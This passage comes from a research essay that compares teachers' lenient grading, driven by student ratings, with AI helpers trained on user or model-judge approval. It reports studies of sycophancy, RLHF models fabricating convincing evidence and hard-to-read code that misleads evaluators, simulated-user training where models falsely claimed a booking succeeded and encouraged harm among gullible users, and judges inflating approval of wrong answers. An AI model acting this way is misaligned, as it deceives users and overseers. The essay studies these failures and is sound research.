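Subtracting the second difference removes changes that affected the whole college, such as a stronger intake of students. Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others, and professors' average rating fell by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 percentage points from about 61 per cent, and the share who did not recommend the professor rose from about 5 per cent to just over 7.

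The rule did not concern teaching, and the entry scores of students who chose the affected courses did not measurably change, so neither better learning nor the choice of courses explains the drop in ratings well. Ratings dropped even though Wellesley doesn't show students their grades until they have submitted their ratings, presumably because students could estimate their grades from marks during the term. A developer who hides a critic's final verdict until the user model has scored the critic may have the same problem if earlier comments have already revealed the verdict.

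If lower grades caused the whole drop, each tenth of a grade point changed ratings by about 0.065 points. That rate can't hold for large changes, because professors' ratings averaged 3.41 before the ceiling, and a full extra grade point would take that average past the top of the scale.

### Pressure on the person who grades

Stroebe argues that this bias began to cause grade inflation, a rise in grades without a matching rise in achievement, when universities started using ratings to decide pay, promotion and tenure. He points out that grades would rise even if students didn't reward high grades and light work, as long as teachers believed they did.

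In a survey of 208 staff at California State University, Fullerton, about two thirds expected stricter grading to lower their ratings, and about as many expected the same from adding more material. At the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, 38 per cent of respondents said they had made their courses easier since student evaluations began, and 22 per cent said they had covered less material. Some of the other changes were improvements, such as stating course aims more clearly, which 40 per cent reported. These are small surveys of people who chose to answer, so they are better evidence that there is pressure to make courses easier than of how many teachers yield to it.

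More recently, teachers at Harvard have described similar pressure. Harvard College (2023) listed the correlation between grades and evaluation scores among the concerns that staff said distorted their grading. After some of them gave fewer A's, several reported lower ratings, as the dean of undergraduate education, Amanda Claybaugh, acknowledged in a message to them. She assured them that reviewers read ratings alongside median grades and students' difficulty ratings. ACTA (2026), an American group of college trustees and alumni, reproduces her message from the student newspaper. The pressure is probably greatest for teachers without permanent posts. Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard This Spring, the Watchword Was Action* reports professors' complaints that realistic grades bring worse evaluations, which can hurt a bid for tenure.

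The history of grades only partly fits Stroebe's argument. American grades rose most steeply in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and began to rise again in the 1980s. The share of colleges collecting student evaluations went from 29 per cent in 1973 to 68 per cent in 1983 and 86 per cent in 1993, so grades were flat for much of the period when evaluations spread fastest. This timing doesn't refute Stroebe, because colleges may have collected ratings without basing promotions on them, but ratings can't be the only cause of grade inflation.

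Marsh, who defends the ratings, defines bias as the influence of things unrelated to effective teaching. By that definition, a link between grades and ratings is not a bias to the extent that both reflect learning. The size of the link also supports the ratings, because if grades account for a tenth of the differences in ratings, the other nine tenths must come from elsewhere. Even Johnson, a critic of the ratings, found that the best predictor of one student's answer was the average answer of the other students, so the ratings clearly reflect something about the course. That could still be lenient grading, since the whole class experiences it. The Wellesley result is harder for defenders to explain, but a loss of 5 percentage points in strong recommendations would not end many careers.

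A small effect on the score can matter more when a training algorithm uses that score. Suppose a critic writes four equally useful assessments of one draft, and the user model gives 7.1 to the two that praise it and 7.0 to the two that don't. The mean is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Group relative policy optimization subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, just as they would be for scores of 9, 9, 5 and 5. Praise counts for less if the assessments also differ in usefulness and the user model's scores reflect that.

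Teachers can also raise their ratings without grading leniently. At the US Air Force Academy and at Bocconi, where highly rated teachers' students later did worse, common exams left little room for lenient grading. Stroebe accepts this and suggests that teachers may instead have raised their ratings by drilling students for the exam or assigning easier reading. Limiting leniency would therefore remove only one of several ways to get a high rating.

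### What leniency costs students

Researchers measuring the harm from lenient grading have to separate a teacher's leniency from the teacher's skill, since both raise grades. They can do this at the US Naval Academy, which assigns first-year students to instructors at random and requires them to take sequences of courses such as Calculus I and II. In calculus, chemistry and physics, a committee grades a common final exam, while the instructor controls part of the course grade.

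Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, used the academy's records from 1997 to 2017 to calculate two effects for each instructor. The exam effect is the amount by which the instructor's students beat the exam results that their background predicted. The course-grade effect is the same calculation for the final grade. They then used both to predict how students did in the next course:

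next grade = α × exam effect + β × course-grade effect + other factors

With the exam effect held constant, a high course-grade effect means that students received better grades than their exam results explain. Instructors who raised exam results also helped students in the next course, so α is positive. But β is negative, as an instructor one standard deviation more lenient lowered students' grades in the next course by 0.08 points in science and mathematics and by 0.14 points in other subjects.

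The second figure is less certain because lenient grading is hard to separate from good teaching. In history and political science, instructors decide what goes on their final exams and how to grade them, and the two effects correlate at .85, compared with .41 in science and mathematics.

The finding probably isn't a statistical artifact of the preferred calculation, which compares students who had the same grade in the first course. A B from a lenient instructor takes less knowledge than a B from a strict one, so in that comparison the lenient instructor's students might do worse later even if leniency had done them no harm. But Insler and colleagues got comparable results without controlling for the earlier grade.

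The harm faded but did not disappear within a year. A lenient instructor in the second calculus course lowered students' grades in the third by 0.15 points, and a lenient one in the first course lowered them by 0.08. Students who had two lenient instructors in a row scored 0.25 points lower than students who had two average ones, while two strict instructors raised the grade by 0.32. The effects of one strict and one lenient instructor cancelled out, in either order.

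Insler and colleagues also found ratings on RateMyProfessors for 321 of the 686 instructors. Students taught by instructors with higher overall ratings got lower grades in the next course. But among instructors whom students rated as equally difficult, the better-liked ones prepared students better, although difficulty mattered about four times as much. Students' opinions contained useful information about teaching, but the overall ratings obscured it because students disliked hard work. Instructors rated as both excellent and easy were particularly harmful, and a dean who looked only at overall ratings would have picked them as the best. These results are less precise than those from the exam records because they rely on about 13 volunteers' opinions per instructor.

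Insler and colleagues explain the harm by suggesting that lenient instructors mislead students about how hard a subject is and how much work the next course will take. Another change at Wellesley makes it plausible that grades affect effort. From 2014, first-semester students there received only a pass or fail, although instructors still recorded letter grades. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana's *Making the (Letter) Grade* (2022) found that these recorded grades fell by 0.13 points. The paper considers worse teaching and a shift towards strictly graded courses as possible causes, and concludes that the drop is consistent with students making less effort.

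Leniency does not harm every student in the same way. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of leniency among high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland. The first is how far a teacher's grades exceed what students' test scores, earlier grades and other characteristics predict. The second applies the same calculation to whether students pass, so it captures a teacher's tendency to turn an F into a D. The two have a correlation of .86 in Los Angeles and about .35 in Maryland, where few students fail. But their estimated effects are very different when each is measured with the other held constant.

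| Outcome for a student whose teachers are one standard deviation more lenient for a year | Raising average grades | Passing marginal students |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test the next year, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No effect |
| English test the next year, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | No effect |
| Graduating from high school within five years | −0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles, −0.1 in Maryland | +0.5 in Los Angeles, +0.2 in Maryland |
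| Enrolling in any college the year after school, Maryland | −0.6 percentage points | No effect |
| Yearly earnings in the first six years after school, Maryland | $56 to $145 lower | Slightly higher, but statistically clear only for the first three years |

The effect on test scores, though it looks tiny, is about a fifth as large in mathematics, and a third as large in English, as the effect of a similar difference in how well teachers raise test scores. The loss was about the same for students with good and poor earlier grades.

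Passing marginal students also made them less likely to repeat a year, by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland. A student who fails a required course can't graduate without retaking it, so one generous decision can keep someone in school. However, the increase in graduation in Los Angeles is significant only at the 10 per cent level. In Maryland, this kind of leniency moved some students from four-year to two-year colleges and reduced the number who finished a bachelor's degree.

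Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher who raises average grades by one standard deviation more than others costs each year's group of about 92 students a total of $213,872 in lifetime earnings, or about $2,300 each. The estimate assumes that the percentage loss in the first six years lasts for their whole careers, which nobody has yet observed.

The schools did not assign students to these teachers at random, so Denning and colleagues checked whether characteristics they had left out, such as results from two years earlier, predicted which students got lenient teachers. They found almost no sign that they did. Students of lenient teachers also did worse later, which is evidence against the possibility that these teachers raised grades by teaching something the tests miss, such as working in groups, since that should have helped students later.

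Only part of this harm carries over to helpers, because a frozen user model can't reduce its effort over time as a student can. A model that revises its drafts on a critic's advice may stop when the critic approves, so lenient approval can end the work too early. If the critic praises every draft, the model also can't use that praise to identify the better ones. Stroebe cites a comparable loss of information at Williams College, where a student's grades in two successive courses correlated at .61 in a department that graded strictly and at .37 in one that graded leniently. The benefit of passing marginal students depends on a rule that failure blocks progress. There might be a similar benefit where a critic can halt a task altogether and rejecting a mediocre plan would be worse than continuing with it.

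### Ceilings and published medians

Wellesley's ceiling lowered grades as intended. Before it, about 29 per cent of grades in the affected departments were straight A's, and the ceiling cut a student's chance of getting one by 14 percentage points. Professors gave more B's and B+'s instead. They did not give some students very low grades to keep the A's for others.

The drop in grades varied widely around the average. Grades fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by about 0.3 for students with the lowest entry scores in verbal or quantitative tests. Butcher and colleagues suggest that the earlier crowding of grades near the top had hidden gaps in performance, and that seeing those gaps would help the college direct academic support to the students who needed it. They also acknowledge that greater pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse.

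In response, enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others, and the number of students majoring in those departments fell by about 30 per cent. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the ceiling did not cover, stayed the same, so the departments were not simply losing popularity for other reasons.

Butcher and colleagues did not measure learning, so we don't know whether students worked harder under the ceiling. Ratings fell because the ceiling left the link between grades and ratings intact. Professors in the affected departments could no longer compete with one another by giving average grades above a B+, but a reviewer comparing them with chemists would have seen their ratings get worse for reasons unrelated to their teaching.

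From spring 2006, average grades in the affected departments rose slightly above the ceiling. Shennan (2019), in *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*, announced that the college would end the ceiling that autumn. Departments must now discuss their grading every year instead. Princeton had already abandoned its own limit in 2014, after ten years. It had told departments to keep A-range grades below 35 per cent, but no comparable university followed, and critics feared that its graduates would look worse to employers.

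Cornell began publishing median course grades in 1998 instead of limiting grades. This let readers tell an A in a strict course from an A in a generous one. But the list also drew students to the generous courses, especially students with lower entry scores. Visits to the website nearly doubled when students were choosing courses.

That shift raises average grades even if no teacher becomes more generous. If about 10 per cent of enrolments move, as at Cornell, from courses with a median of B to courses with a median of A, one point higher, the average rises by about 0.1 points. Publishing medians gave readers of a grade more accurate information, but it also helped students avoid strict teachers.

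Harvard will try a different ceiling from autumn 2027, limiting A's in each course to 20 per cent of the students plus four. A class of 10 can have 6 A's and a class of 100 can have 24. Harvard College (2026) proposed the extra four because small courses attract advanced and highly motivated students. A's made up 60 per cent of undergraduate letter grades in 2025, up from 24 per cent in 2005, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. The faculty approved the limit in May 2026 by 458 votes to 201. Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of all grades, according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*.

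The limit leaves much room for leniency because it doesn't apply to A-minuses. A teacher of 100 students could give 24 A's and 76 A-minuses. If an A-minus counts as 3.67 points, the class would average 3.75, far above Wellesley's 3.33. Harvard will also award honours based on students' average percentile rank instead of their average grade. Students aiming for honours will then have less reason to look for a generous teacher, because generous grading can't move a whole class up the ranking.

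| Measure | Grades | Ratings of teachers | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellesley's ceiling, 2004 to 2019 | Fell by 0.17 points in the affected departments | Fell by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 4 | Not measured |
| Cornell's published medians, from 1998 | Rose, as students moved to lenient courses | No evidence | No evidence |
| Harvard's limit on A's, from autumn 2027 | Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third | Not yet known | Not yet known |

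A university could also leave grades alone and, as Stroebe suggests, use ratings mainly to identify unacceptable teaching and stop celebrating the top scorers. The Naval Academy results give this some support, because instructors in both the top and bottom quarters by overall rating left students worse prepared than the middle half did. Teachers with acceptable ratings would then gain nothing by inflating grades to raise them further. Developers could similarly cap a helper's reward at a certain approval score, although the helper could still use flattery to reach that score.

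They could also copy the ceilings by limiting how often a critic may approve a draft. A fixed quota would work poorly for a user model whose drafts vary, since the critic would have to find fault with good work in an easy batch. And as long as approval remained the reward, training could still favour other things that please the user model, such as a warm tone or an easy explanation.

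## Helpers trained on their users' approval

A user who rates an answer can see at once whether it is polite, confident and in line with what they already think. Finding out whether it is correct may take an hour of checking or knowledge they don't have, which is often why they asked. Training on their ratings therefore reinforces the qualities they can see. Accuracy will rise with approval if correct answers also look better to them, but the ratings don't discourage wrong answers that look just as good. The best-known result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its users or flatters them when the facts don't justify it.

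### How approval becomes agreement

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the helper can either go along with it or correct it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes agreement more common. It does so when agreeing answers are over-represented among the helper's highest-scoring ones. If all agreeing answers receive one score and all corrections another, their result reduces to

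odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Say the helper agrees with the mistake 30 per cent of the time at first, and users score agreement one point higher. Training then raises the share to 41 per cent with a β of 0.5, 54 per cent with a β of 1 and 76 per cent with a β of 2. A helper that starts at 1 per cent only reaches about 3 per cent with a β of 1, so one that reliably knows the facts has some protection.

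Real scores vary within each group, and strong training depends mostly on the highest ones. So a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common, even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had averaged higher, and less often on the rest.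 The difference in average scores therefore predicted whether optimisation would increase or reduce agreement.

Who gives the rating may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports which answers three groups of people chose when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, picked the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points among paid workers who imagined they had written the request, and −2.3 points among annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values.

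These figures fit the conjecture, but others don't. Across all claims, the paid workers favoured agreement slightly more (10.6 points) than the Arena voters did (8.6 points). Much of that preference was harmless because the claims were valid. The three groups saw different questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating answers to one's own question.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

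Early evidence came from ratings that companies were already using for training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from which people had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people picked. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

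They then examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For 266 misconceptions, they wrote a bare correction, a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply scored higher in 45 per cent of cases. Each persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these results show how well a highly polished falsehood can score but are weak evidence about ordinary wrong answers.

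Optimising for those scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to what the user liked and repeated users' mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy declined when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether this kind of training also makes errors harder for people to detect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They scored the first with reward models fitted to human judgements. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

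Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. The people evaluating answers read the model's argument, decided which of two options was right, and were paid more if they chose correctly, so they were using the help as well as judging it.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False-positive rate, before and after training |
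|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

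The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which missed the code's errors. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of them, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not put in less effort.

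When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The three-minute time limit probably made the problem worse, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

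Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI's update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because the changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much sycophancy a given amount of user feedback causes. OpenAI still considers the ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

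Before releasing the update, OpenAI let a small number of users try it, then looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. A model trained partly on such ratings would be expected to do well on this test even if its advice had not improved. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later promised that such concerns could block a release even when user data looked good.

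In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

### Training on simulated users

A simulation can test the effect of user ratings without the other changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, and these users rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings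 because it learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, not from pairs.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error, which the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
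| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model almost never showed it in most of these settings. The booking task is the closest to ordinary work with a helper model. The customer can't see that the booking failed, just as a user model given a summary of documents it hasn't read can't see what the helper left out.

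Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user in the setting about personal problems. Some had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others did not reward it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were of the first kind, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned this when their descriptions did not state that they were gullible.

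Average ratings would barely reveal such behaviour. If harmful encouragement raises the share of good ratings from 40 to 90 per cent among 2 per cent of users, the overall share rises by one percentage point. A helper that serves several user models could similarly learn to flatter those that reward flattery and give sound help to the rest. This is a reason to compare approval with accuracy separately for each user model.

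The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75 per cent of the training set. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model then discouraged the user from travelling, which was subtler than falsely claiming success. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and adding safety data improved the scores of models that were still harmful in use.

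Williams and colleagues deliberately made the simulated users easy to exploit, and they acknowledge that these users' ratings do not represent those of real users in every setting. The results therefore don't predict how often real users' ratings would produce such behaviour. But larger models, up to one with 27 billion parameters, also learned the behaviour.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Studies from late 2026 differ on how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training, using three tests for each model. Models that had only learned to imitate sample answers already reached at least 92 per cent of the score measured after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by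 4.2 percentage points on average.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models trained only to predict text gave up correct answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time. These models are not built for conversation, so the discrepancy may come from how the researchers presented the questions. Both studies still found plenty of sycophancy in models whose only further training was to imitate sample answers.

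A helper may therefore be sycophantic before anyone trains it on approval, so a developer needs to measure its sycophancy before that training to know how much the approval score added. These studies don't show that user ratings are safe, because the preference data in standard training recipes differs from live ratings by the people being helped. Rewarding checkable answers doesn't fully prevent sycophancy either. Agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent in the final stage of OLMo 3's training, which rewarded such answers.

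Finished models differ widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, claims that called for correction or at least some doubt. The share of replies that wrongly agreed with the user ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in the older GPT-4o Mini. Models wrongly agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2 per cent) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0 per cent).

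A helper trained for one frozen user model doesn't need a profile of that user, because training can fit the helper to the user's preferences. The helper may also agree more when the user seems less open to disagreement, for example when the user presents a plan as settled instead of asking whether it is sound.

A single score is a poor measure of a model's sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two well-known tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give in to wrong factual claims, and the least on a test of whether they flatter people's self-image.

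### Praise as a lenient grade

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure praise from language models much as researchers measure lenient grading:

excess praise = praise given − praise that the work and the person's ability warrant, or zero if that is negative

The researchers estimated how much praise was warranted from the quality of the user's contribution and how well such a user could be expected to do. By this measure, it is excessive to congratulate an engineer on a simple sum, but not a five-year-old. They found excess praise in 12.0 per cent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 per cent from GPT-5.4, 29.0 per cent from Qwen3 30B and 32.3 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other and with the researchers on what was excessive.

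Excess praise was most common on questions with no answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9 per cent of contributions on moral questions, but 1.3 per cent in economics and 0.3 per cent in chemistry. Checkable answers seem to limit excess praise, so a critic that comments on plans or drafts will probably be more lenient than one that checks calculations.

The comparison also depends on whether generosity earns better ratings, as it does for teachers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in which it did. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those who were endorsed rated the model's replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also more convinced that they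 had been right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

Those participants wanted advice about their behaviour, whereas a critic assesses a piece of work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to the critic's situation, since its participants wrote with the help of an AI assistant. Assistants instructed to be sycophantic gave in to wrong claims much more often than one instructed to be objective. Here too, users gave the sycophantic assistants better ratings for respect and satisfaction, although the quality of the finished writing did not measurably differ. The study did not follow users long enough to look for the later harm that lenient teachers cause.

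Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that as a model validated people more, their trust in it and their opinion of its competence first rose and then fell. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people seem to welcome enthusiastic support but dislike open grovelling. Training on ratings would therefore tend to produce moderate flattery, which is harder to notice in a sample of outputs than extreme flattery.

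The comparison with students is weakest on motive. A student benefits from a high grade and may resent a low one, but a frozen user model gains nothing from praise. It could still give higher scores to helpers that praise it if training on human preferences had taught it to favour warm replies, or if, like some students, it treated a favourable assessment as a sign of good help.

### When the user is a model

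Few experiments train a helper on the approval of a model that has to use the help. Liang and colleagues did so in a simulated shop, and Williams and colleagues did so with simulated users who were deciding whether to try something harmful. The users in the second experiment acted on the advice and kept rating the conversation, but their ratings still rewarded bad advice because the harmful act felt good at first. In both experiments the user model plays a person, and neither shows how a model would rate help with its own coding or research task, where an answer key could reveal whether the help had worked.

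Models that simulate people may also approve of help too readily. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites evidence that they inherit the agreeableness of the language models behind them. Yu and Rau found that models ranked replies with different amounts of flattery in the same order as people did but gave them different scores. So even if a developer can trust a user model's ranking of two pieces of help, they could be wrong to treat a particular score as good enough.

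Rating instructions can add to the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised replies that challenged them. A small model trained for 1,000 steps with a judge following such instructions wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent under instructions that favoured the opposite values. After ten steps, the gap was only 0.3 points. The researchers chose 20 values that were likely to have this effect, while randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. These judges only scored replies, but a user model also needs rating instructions, and asking it to reward "supportive" help could have the same result.

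User models also seem inclined to follow advice. In experiments by Polezhaev and colleagues, the user models followed most of the critic's advice exactly or in part. A model that has acted on bad advice may approve of the advice because its own later steps are consistent with it. Those experiments can't confirm this because they rewarded outcomes and did not collect approval scores.

Developers look for a substitute for results partly because measuring results can be slow and expensive. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, each run of the user model took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, so the developers tried rewarding the advisor for matching a teacher model's advice. The reward rose on the training questions, but the user model's answers did not improve. Approval would be a similarly cheap substitute, and it too could rise without the user model's answers improving.

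A developer can at least check what a user model prefers before training a helper on its ratings. One way is to adapt Shapira and colleagues' comparison by taking correct and incorrect versions of the same help, adding a compliment to some of them, and having the user model rate them all. If adding the compliment raises the score more than correcting the error does, training on that score will favour compliments over corrections.

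## Training against a model judge: when approval rises and accuracy does not

Approval also rises without accuracy in school arithmetic, where the judge only has to decide whether an answer is right. Flattery can't explain this case, because there is no user to please. Each problem has a single numerical answer, so researchers can count how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

### A model that trains on its own verdicts

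Zhou worked with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou then trained the model on these verdicts with direct preference optimization and ran the whole cycle twice.

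Zhou also switched off the longer reasoning that the model normally does before it replies, and required it to give a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. As a result, accuracy was only about 21 per cent, although the same model solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked out its own answers as a judge. The restriction imitates a model at the limit of its ability and leaves many wrong answers to study.

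On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. The share of correct answers went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. In a smaller test with five training cycles, acceptance stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy did not measurably improve.

As a control, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate hardly moved. When the judge's verdicts were the reward instead, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. But this restricted model learned very little even from perfect rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can inflate approval, and weaker evidence about how much a judge's rewards could improve the accuracy of a model with more to learn.

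The wrong answers became more convincing. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted as correct rose from 65 to 89 per cent with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44 to 93 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, so the model had not just learned to write longer answers.

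### How large the gap can get

A judge's acceptances consist of the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Writing the true-positive rate as 1 minus the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers rejected) and subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the earlier formula for the judge–truth gap:

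gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, Zhou's model had an accuracy of 0.209. The judge's false-positive rate was 0.651 and its true-positive rate 0.964, so its false-negative rate was 0.036:

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507

Before training, the judge overstated accuracy by 51 points. Training widened the gap to 73.5 points, so more than two thirds of the final gap predated it.

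The gap between approval and accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, right or wrong. The false-positive rate is then 1 and the false-negative rate 0, so the gap is 1 − accuracy. If 20 per cent of answers are correct, for example, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 80 percentage points. This limit follows from arithmetic, and the experiments show how close training comes to it.

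| Zhou's setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 4-billion model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| School mathematics, 8-billion model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| School mathematics, 4-billion model, reasoning step by step | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, 4-billion model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

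Approval did not exceed accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89 per cent of the time and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap between approval and accuracy was small because the model gave few wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54 per cent of those after training. The small average gap therefore gives little protection to someone who receives a wrong answer.

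A model's own error rate on a task is a better guide to the size of the gap than the task's reputation for difficulty. On difficult competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 64 per cent accuracy by reasoning, and the gap before training was only 9 points.

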